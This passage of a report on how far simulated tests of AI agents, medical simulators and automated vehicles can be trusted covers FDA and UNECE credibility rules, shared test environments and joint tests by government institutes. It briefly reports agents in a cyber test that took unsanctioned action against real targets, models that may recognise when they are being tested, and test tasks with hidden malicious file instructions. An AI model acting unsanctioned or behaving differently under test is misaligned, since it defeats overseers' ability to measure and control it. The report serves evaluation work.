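| Question | Which of two agents is better? | Will the agent wrongly refund no more than 1 in 200 customers? |
| Context of use | Simulated scores rank the agents, and staff approve every refund | Simulated conversations are the main evidence |
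| Influence on the decision | Moderate | High |
| Harm from an error | Low, because staff catch most mistakes | Moderate, because mistakes repeat until somebody notices |
| Evidence required | A few real conversations to check the ranking | Many real conversations, some with confused or dishonest customers, and human checks of the verdicts |

By the $3/n$ rule, the shop would need 600 representative real conversations without a wrongful refund to support the second decision directly. It could collect them during the supervised pilot. Alternatively, it could reduce the harm, for example by having staff review every refund above \$50, and then accept weaker evidence. If a pharmacy wanted to use the same agent for repeat prescriptions, the shop's evidence would no longer be enough, even with the same simulator and scores, because a wrong decision could injure someone.

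The procedure sets no pass mark. The manufacturer proposes the goals, and an optimistic manufacturer may understate the simulation's influence to set easy ones. The FDA's 2023 guidance covers simulators built from physical or physiological equations but excludes stand-alone machine-learning models, such as a language model that plays a customer or a neural network that predicts video. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that applies much the same steps to AI models used as evidence in decisions about drugs.

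### The UN's approach to automated driving

Governments negotiate international vehicle rules at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Under its approach to automated driving, manufacturers have to test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, operate a safety management system, and monitor their vehicles after release, according to *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UNECE documents. They bring the evidence together in a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market.

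The methods make up for some of one another's weaknesses. A simulator can run dangerous scenarios thousands of times. Track tests show whether a real car responds the same way in a few of those scenarios, and road tests include events that nobody thought to script. An audit of the safety management system examines how the company finds and handles hazards. In-service monitoring can catch problems that all of these missed. For example, Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known school-bus failure soon after the faulty software went into broad use.

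UNECE also expects manufacturers to justify their simulation tools. UNECE (2024) included principles for this in its rules on driver control assistance systems, which steer and brake while a driver keeps watch. They apply to the whole virtual toolchain, the linked set of simulators and other programs that produces a result. An assessor considers five properties:

- Capability is what the toolchain can simulate and what risks come with using it.
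- Accuracy is how well its results match real measurements.
- Correctness is how sound its data and calculations are.
- Usability covers the training of the people who use it and the way the company manages it.
- Fitness for purpose is how well it suits the particular vehicle system and the conditions in which that system will drive.

As in V&V 40, the depth of the assessment depends on how much the simulated results influence the decision and how badly an error could hurt people. The European Union had already set criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains in its 2022 rules on approving fully automated vehicles.

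### The global rules of 2026

In June 2026, UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The forum needed two because countries belong to different treaties.

The first is a UN Regulation under a 1958 treaty. In countries that apply such a regulation, an authority approves each type of vehicle, and the countries recognise one another's approvals. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It is not yet in force. The UN Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and the treaty's members have six months from the notification to object, according to a UN notice (United Nations, 2026). The regulation therefore can't count as adopted under the treaty before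 late January 2027.

The second is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 treaty, which the United States has also joined. It doesn't bind carmakers directly. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA explains that each member is expected to start bringing all or part of the regulation into national law, and that a country that finds it can't do so must explain why in writing. China's representative said China's national rules would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions.

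Both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, as Japan's representative explained in a session report published in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). This makes it harder for a company to train its system for a known list of tests, but it also leaves much more to the assessor's judgement. Under the 1958 treaty, a lenient assessment in one country can allow a car onto the roads of other countries.

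The duties for simulation mostly concern disclosure and explanation. The simulation company rFpro, which benefits from such rules, summarised the draft in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*. Manufacturers would have to describe the limits, assumptions and sources of uncertainty of their toolchains, estimate numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. An amendment to the Global Technical Regulation, proposed on 10 June, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each toolchain (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

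Regulators have yet to settle how large a difference is acceptable. UNECE's guidance on the new rules, which will cover the credibility of simulation, is due for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation 185 could take effect before then. A separate workshop in May 2026 discussed virtual testing for vehicle rules in general. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists safety margins, credibility levels and the skills auditors need among the points still to be agreed.

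The assessor can also run confirmatory tests. Under guidance proposed to UNECE and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, these tests may be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's capabilities. They may include situations at or beyond the limits of the conditions the system is designed for. If the assessor uses the manufacturer's own toolchain, any errors in it will also affect the confirmatory tests.

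### The weakest-link rule

The FDA's and UNECE's assessors weigh several kinds of evidence without a formula for combining them. Singh and colleagues propose one. They first list six kinds of assumption behind any claim that a system is ready for deployment:

- fidelity;
- coverage of the relevant scenarios;
- observability, or whether the test records what matters;
- containment of any harm;
- transfer to the real world;
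- governance, which includes whether outsiders can audit the evidence.

For the calculation they use a more detailed list of fifteen dimensions, such as timing and the realism of networks. They grade the evidence on each as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and treat evidence that nobody can assess as absent. The overall support for a deployment claim $D$ is then

$$E(D)=\min_{d\in\text{Rel}(D)}e(d),$$

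where $e(d)$ is the grade on dimension $d$ and $\text{Rel}(D)$ contains the dimensions whose failure would be enough to invalidate the claim.

Suppose a self-driving system passes nearly all its tests in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and its developer claims it is ready for city streets. Singh and colleagues grade the evidence as strong on control over the scenarios, moderate on fidelity, and weak on timing and transfer. The claim therefore has only weak support, however many more simulated tests the system passes. The same results can be strong evidence for a narrower claim, for example that a software update hasn't made the system worse in the simulator.

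More realism doesn't always help. For example, a program that detects attacks on a water-treatment plant was tested on a small physical plant with real sensors and controllers. The evidence is strong on six dimensions, but nobody has established that the detector would work at another plant, and testing it on a more detailed copy of the first plant wouldn't establish that either.

Taking the minimum is too strict when one kind of evidence can make up for another. For example, an inaccurate grocery simulator can still contribute to an unbiased estimate of a robot's average success if the tester has enough representative paired trials. Singh and colleagues could answer that fidelity is then unnecessary for that claim and drops out of $\text{Rel}(D)$, but the verdict would then depend largely on which dimensions the analyst includes.

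They try to limit that freedom by taking the necessary dimensions from safety standards, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Where no standard exists, they use a list of threats and accept that the verdict is easier to dispute. The difficulty shows in one of their own examples, where they conclude that success on mock websites gives no support to the claim that an agent can safely use someone's real accounts, because the test had no consequences for real accounts. Such consequences are not among the fifteen dimensions, and on the ones they do discuss, the lowest grade would have been weak instead of absent.

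The rule can also be too lenient, because small weaknesses add up. If a claim depends on five independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 59%. Caban's formula allows for this because it treats a test's errors as losses that multiply. Singh and colleagues say their grades are not probabilities, but a reader who takes a minimum grade of "moderate" as a cautious overall estimate could still be too confident.

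A minimum also hides information, since a test with one weak dimension can get the same grade as a test with five. Singh and colleagues note that specialists in simulation credibility considered such a rule but chose to report the scores separately. A regulator could do both, using the minimum to spot exaggerated claims and the separate grades to decide what to test next. The FDA's decision on the diabetes simulator is compatible with the rule because the agency accepted the simulator as support for a much narrower claim than the safety of an algorithm for home use.

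### What an EU regulatory sandbox certifies

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes for AI systems. A company that takes part receives, on request, written proof of the activities it completed successfully. The supervising authority also writes an exit report on the results and what the participants learned.

The company can use these documents in its conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Assessors and market authorities must take them into account favourably, which may speed up the procedure. The documents don't replace the assessment or certify that the system is safe. The company remains liable for harm to other people during the trial, although authorities can't fine it for breaking the Act if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith.

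Taking part does not validate a simulator either. The authority may ask how well simulated results match real ones, but a company could receive a favourable report on its risk management without any such comparison.

### General-purpose models

No comparable credibility requirement seems to exist for simulated tests of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under the AI Act, developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and document adversarial testing. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, comes closer, because its signatories agree to make their evaluations externally valid, so that the results can be used as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. But the code sets no limit on the sim-to-real gap and doesn't require developers to compare simulated runs with matching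 real ones.

A general-purpose model has no single context of use, so a developer can complete the second step of V&V 40 only for a specific claim, such as how often the model will lie about its tools in ordinary chats, and not for the model as a whole. OpenAI made forecasts of this kind for GPT-5.4, and chose to compare them with the real rates and publish the errors. A regulator could require the same from every large developer.

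Such a requirement would also have to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested. Vehicle regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The European Union now also measures emissions on public roads, using portable instruments attached to the car. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed the cars to recognise tests, whereas a language model may learn to do so without anyone intending it.

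## Sharing environments, scenarios and results

An outsider who doubts a developer's simulation results needs the same environment, scenarios and scoring rule to repeat the test, but often only the developer has them. In shared testing, several organisations use the same environments, scenarios, hidden tests or results.

The case for shared testing starts from cost, and each of its steps is only partly right. The argument is that realistic environments are expensive, but AI companies already pay for many of them to train their models, and software is cheap to copy. Other organisations could therefore test in the same environments for little extra money. Buyers could then compare products on the same tests, and outsiders could check what developers claim.

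### What sharing saves

Barber and Denain report a price of \$300,000 for a faithful copy of Slack. At that price, ten companies that each built their own would spend \$3 million in total. If they shared one copy and each spent \$30,000 adapting it, they would spend \$600,000 in total.

Adapting it may cost more than that, because there are several competing formats for environments. *CUBE* (2026) proposes a standard that lets developers wrap a benchmark once and then use it for testing, training and generating data. But the paper compares this standard with four other frameworks with overlapping aims, and moving an environment from one to another takes work. Somebody also has to maintain the shared copy, since outside changes can break it, as happened to OSWorld's browser tasks. Software is cheap to copy, but robots and people who play customers cost about as much for the hundredth trial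 as for the first.

Common environments make results easier to compare. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) traces the practice to the Arcade Learning Environment of 2013, which gave researchers one interface to hundreds of Atari games, and to OpenAI Gym in 2016. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) likens such environments to the control variables in an experiment. But in 2018 Henderson and colleagues documented how much random variation and the settings of the learning programs affected reported gains, even in standard environments.

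Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) raises a different problem. A test has to suit the system's purpose, users and tools, so a bank's results are hard to compare with a toy shop's. The two could share a mock database, but each would need its own policies and customers.

### Whether companies would share

AI companies often buy environments without exclusive rights, so many of them evidently don't think secrecy is worth paying for. But publishing an environment is very different from selling it to three companies. A supplier that gave its environments away would have nothing left to sell, and an AI company that did so would help its rivals train better models.

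Companies have more reason to share the software that connects models to environments, because it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. OpenEnv is one example. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), its technical committee includes NVIDIA, Hugging Face, Prime Intellect and Meta's PyTorch group, some of which compete with one another.

Companies might also give away environments they no longer need because their models already solve most of the tasks. Such tasks are too easy to teach the models much, but they can still be good for testing robustness. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time when all goes well, a tester can easily measure how much faulty tools or hostile customers reduce that figure. The effect is much harder to measure if the agent succeeds only 3% of the time to begin with, because its success rate has little room to fall.

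### Whether training environments suit robustness tests

An unmodified training environment is a poor robustness test. Developers choose training tasks for their difficulty, so testers can't infer from the mix of tasks how often each situation occurs in real use. The graders also usually check only the result, not how the agent reached it.

Its software can still be worth reusing. A tester could keep a mock shop's database and tools, for example, then write new scenarios in realistic proportions, make some tools fail, have some customers try to cheat, and check the shop's rules at every step. At Barber and Denain's prices of \$200 to \$2,000 per task, a hundred new tasks would cost \$20,000 to \$200,000, less than the most expensive environments.

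New tasks don't make a familiar environment unfamiliar, because an agent may have picked up habits that work only in that shop. If companies disclosed where each model had trained, a tester could put every model in an environment new to it, but the tests would then differ between models and the scores would no longer be comparable. To get comparable scores in an unfamiliar environment, a tester has to build one that no company has trained in, and so loses most of the savings.

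### What organisations can share

Publishing the environment's code is the most complete form of sharing. Inspect, an open-source program from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives testers a standard way to write and run tests for language models and record every step. Institutes in several countries have used it in joint tests.

OpenEnv standardises the environment itself. Every environment offers the same few commands, such as resetting it or carrying out an action, so a program that can use one environment can use the others. The company Prime Intellect runs a public collection called the Environments Hub and uses it to train its own models. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) explains that each environment there is a separate package with a version number. Two testers can therefore confirm that they ran the same test. The test's name alone doesn't guarantee this, as the changes to τ²-bench showed.

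NVIDIA and the company Lightwheel built Isaac Lab-Arena for testing robots in simulation. A tester combines a robot, a scene, an object and a task, and can replace one object with another, such as a microwave with a power drill, without rewriting the rest of the test. Lightwheel has published more than 250 tasks for it, and NVIDIA's laboratories use it to test their own robot models. NVIDIA announced it as an unfinished early version and described validating the tests against real robots as a future goal.

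Organisations can also share only the scenarios. ASAM, an industry standards body, publishes OpenSCENARIO, a file format for describing what each road user does and when. A file might specify that a school bus puts out its stop arm when the test car is 30 metres away. Any simulator that supports the format can run the file, but the results may differ because each simulator has its own physics and sensor images. Organisations can contribute driving scenarios to Safety Pool, a database led by the University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI. To estimate a failure rate from a scenario in a database, testers also need to know how often it occurs in real driving.

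With hidden tests, a third party keeps the scenarios secret and runs each developer's system on them. In the CARLA Leaderboard, for instance, developers submit their driving software and the organisers run it on secret routes in the CARLA simulator.

Real-world results are the most expensive to share. RoboArena spreads the cost over laboratories at seven universities that use the same type of robot. An evaluator chooses a task, runs two policies without knowing which is which, and records which did better. The RoboArena paper reports that more than 600 such comparisons ranked seven policies more accurately than conventional tests in one place. RoboArena provides only real trials, but others can add simulated ones. *MolmoSpaces* did so without having to run the real trials itself.

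Reports of failures take little effort to share, although they can be embarrassing. After its agents attacked real targets in July 2026, the UK institute published an account of the incident. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that the agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, most of them with Mythos 5 and some with GPT-5.6 Sol, which are models from two different companies. Including the total makes the report much more useful, because other testers can see that the problem was common in this exercise, which a list of ten incidents would not show.

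### Joint tests by government institutes

A network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union is the longest-running example of governments sharing the testing of language models. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

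The network learned early on that institutes can run the same test and get different results. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems. Singapore's institute measured 89.9% accuracy and the American institute 96.4%. The institutes compared their code and records and traced the gap to differences in how their programs read the answers and how long they let the model write. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's figure was 96.2%.

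In July 2025, the network published a larger exercise in which institutes tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests. One covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, in others a file contained a hidden malicious instruction, and in others a harmless request was easy to carry out unsafely. Singapore ran the tests with simulated tools, and institutes from seven countries checked translations or judged the agents' behaviour.

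One model behaved safely in about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%. But the method accounted for some of these results:

- Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool it referred to, so the tool failed.
- A simulated GitHub search didn't accept the syntax that the real one does, and agents kept using the real syntax.
- Annotators disagreed about whether some tasks were malicious. Some always chose a pass or a fail, while others more often marked a run as impossible to judge.
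- Two language models that also judged the runs disagreed with the human annotators in 15–36% and 23–41% of cases. They were usually more lenient, but stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

One model leaked sensitive information less often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team thought this was because the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, not because it was more careful. If so, the model will become less safe as its Farsi improves.

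The other set of tests covered cybersecurity. The UK, Australian and EU institutes gave two more models 119 tasks from two public benchmarks, one of them in a version written by their American counterpart. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect on the success rate.

The instructions for one task were to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". This mistake caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. In one of the benchmarks, a keyword search found signs of an environment fault in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. More capable agents might have worked around these faults, but the test probably understated what both models could do.

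Even the written findings contain an error, which readers can detect only because the full report is public. In the analysis by Seah and colleagues, raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened Model E's performance but hardly affected Model F's. Their summary swaps the two models, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the mistake.

Singapore and South Korea then tried something more informative. They agreed on the scenarios and the main test settings, but each built its own environment. The tasks were ordinary office and customer-service work in which an agent might leak data by accident. Each institute ran three models ten times on each of 11 scenarios, 660 runs in all. These results are from Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026):

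| | Singapore's environment | South Korea's environment |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, fully safe runs | 57% | 35% |
| Model B, fully safe runs | 36% | 14% |
| Model C, fully safe runs | 14% | 3% |
| Model A, fully safe and correct | 39% | 8% |
| Model B, fully safe and correct | 14% | 3% |
| Model C, fully safe and correct | 2% | 0% |

The three models ranked in the same order in both environments, though this would happen by chance one time in six. Scores from different environments can't be compared directly. Comparing Model A's score from South Korea with Model B's from Singapore would wrongly suggest that the two models are equally safe.

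The institutes attribute the gap to differences in their set-ups and in the software around the model. For example, South Korea's agents had to call the simulated user as a tool, whereas Singapore's software alternated between the agent and the user (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). The institutes kept such differences deliberately, to see the same problem under different conditions.

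The comparison also revealed a weakness in the safety measure. In South Korea's environment, Models B and C each met about 60% of the safety criteria that the judge could assess. But Model C got so little done that 82% of its safety criteria never applied, so its score was based on 47 criteria, compared with 365 for Model B.

If the institutes had shared a single environment, they would have got similar scores and might not have learned how much those scores depended on the set-up. Sharing the code is better for checking a developer's arithmetic, while separate environments are better for finding out whether a conclusion holds beyond one simulator.

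### The costs of sharing, and their remedies

Public tests can end up in training data. The usual remedy is to keep the scenarios secret, but this is hard to do completely. If a tester runs a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives every message and can read the scenarios. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, but the tester has little means of checking. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because it could read them.

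When everyone uses the same simulator, they share its mistakes, which engineers call common-mode error. Suppose ten companies test their agents in separate simulators, each with an independent 20% chance of missing a certain fault. On average two companies will miss it, but the chance that all ten do is about one in ten million. If they share one simulator, the average is still two, but there is a 20% chance that all ten miss the fault and no company has a different result to warn the others.

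Shared judges have the same problem. In their survey of programs that control machines, Li and colleagues cite a test of 13 automated judges of robot tasks. The best judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. If every laboratory used that judge, they would all get much the same wrong verdicts.

The remedy is a second environment built by a different team, as in the exercise by Singapore and South Korea. This costs more, and the two environments may still share errors, as the two smart-home simulators did. Singapore and South Korea wrote their scenarios together and based their tools on the same published software, so a mistake in the scenarios or the software could have affected both countries' tests. When two simulators disagree, only real trials can show which is more accurate.

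Records of real use would make the best scenarios, but they contain private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll point out that AI companies can't share them even with one another, so no company can replay its rivals' traffic. They propose that people donate conversations to public collections such as WildChat, and that companies check these against their private data. But the checks so far show large errors for the kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, and donors may leave out sensitive conversations. A company could instead run an outsider's test on its own records and report only the totals, but outsiders would then have to trust the company or send an auditor.

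Some environments are too dangerous to publish. A mock laboratory that measures whether an agent can help to make a biological weapon could also train an agent to do it. Government institutes can keep such environments private and publish only their methods and overall results, but then few people can look for mistakes, and a developer that disputes a result can't repeat the test. In the agent tests published in 2025, the network avoided some of this difficulty by using mostly public benchmarks. However, the institutes withheld the names of the models, so a company can't use the scores to choose between agents.

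### A shared test for customer-service agents

Suppose ten companies that sell customer-service agents to online shops agree on a shared test and pay an independent operator to run it.

The operator publishes 200 practice scenarios with the environment's code and its scoring program. Companies may train on these scenarios, and anyone can report faults. Scores on the practice scenarios don't count towards a pass.

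The operator also keeps 300 hidden scenarios, which include confused customers and customers who try to cheat, in the proportions that shops find in their own records. A different language model plays the customers in these scenarios, so that an agent gains less from having adapted to the model used in the practice set. Every three months the operator moves the 100 oldest hidden scenarios to the practice set and replaces them with new ones. New scenarios cost \$200 to \$2,000 each, and each company's share is between \$2,000 and \$20,000 a quarter. Each company may enter only one version of its agent per quarter, because a company that entered twenty could advertise the one that scored highest by luck.

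Rotation also helps to detect leaks. Suppose an agent passes 90% of the 200 older hidden scenarios and 68% of the 100 new ones. The new ones may be harder, so the operator also runs an old agent that was last updated before any of the scenarios existed. The old agent passes 72% and 70%. The first agent's score therefore fell 20 points more than the difference in difficulty explains. With this many scenarios, chance would rarely produce a gap that large, although it could easily produce one of 10 points.

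The companies also contribute to a fund for real trials. For each agent, the operator draws 100 hidden scenarios at random and has paid participants play the customers. At the pace that Seshadri and colleagues expected, this takes about 16 hours per agent. One agent's results might look like this:

| | Passed with people | Failed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 66 | 14 |
| Failed in simulation | 2 | 18 |

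The agent passed 80% of the simulated trials but 68% of the trials with people, so the simulated pass rate was 12 points too high. The false clearance risk was 14 out of 80, or 17.5%.

With results for ten agents, the operator can check whether the simulator is equally wrong about all of them, which no company could do alone. Each agent's correction has a standard error of about 4 points. If the ten corrections vary by about that much, chance could explain the differences, and the operator can use the average correction as a first estimate for a new agent. If they vary much more, the simulator's error differs between agents, and the companies shouldn't use simulated scores to rank them.

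Finally, the operator publishes what a pass supports. Suppose an agent passes if its success rate with people is above 55% with 95% confidence. For the agent in the table, the confidence interval runs from about 58% to 76%, so it passes. The statement would say:

- This version of the agent completes between 58% and 76% of requests like those in the hidden set, under the shop policy used in the test.
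- The customers were paid participants who wrote in English and had no money of their own at stake.
- The agent made no unauthorised refund in the 100 trials with people, which rules out only rates above about 3%.
- The pass doesn't cover other languages, organised fraud or attempts to take control of the agent.
- It lapses when the company changes the agent or its instructions.

The scheme has two weaknesses. The companies pay the operator and might press for easier scenarios, so shops should have a say in which scenarios are used. All ten companies also depend on one environment, so each quarter the operator could have another team independently rebuild 30 of the hidden scenarios and check whether the agents rank in roughly the same order.

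Shops that use the agents would report failures, along with the number of conversations in which they could have occurred. The operator would remove the names of shops and customers and turn the reports into hidden scenarios for the next quarter.
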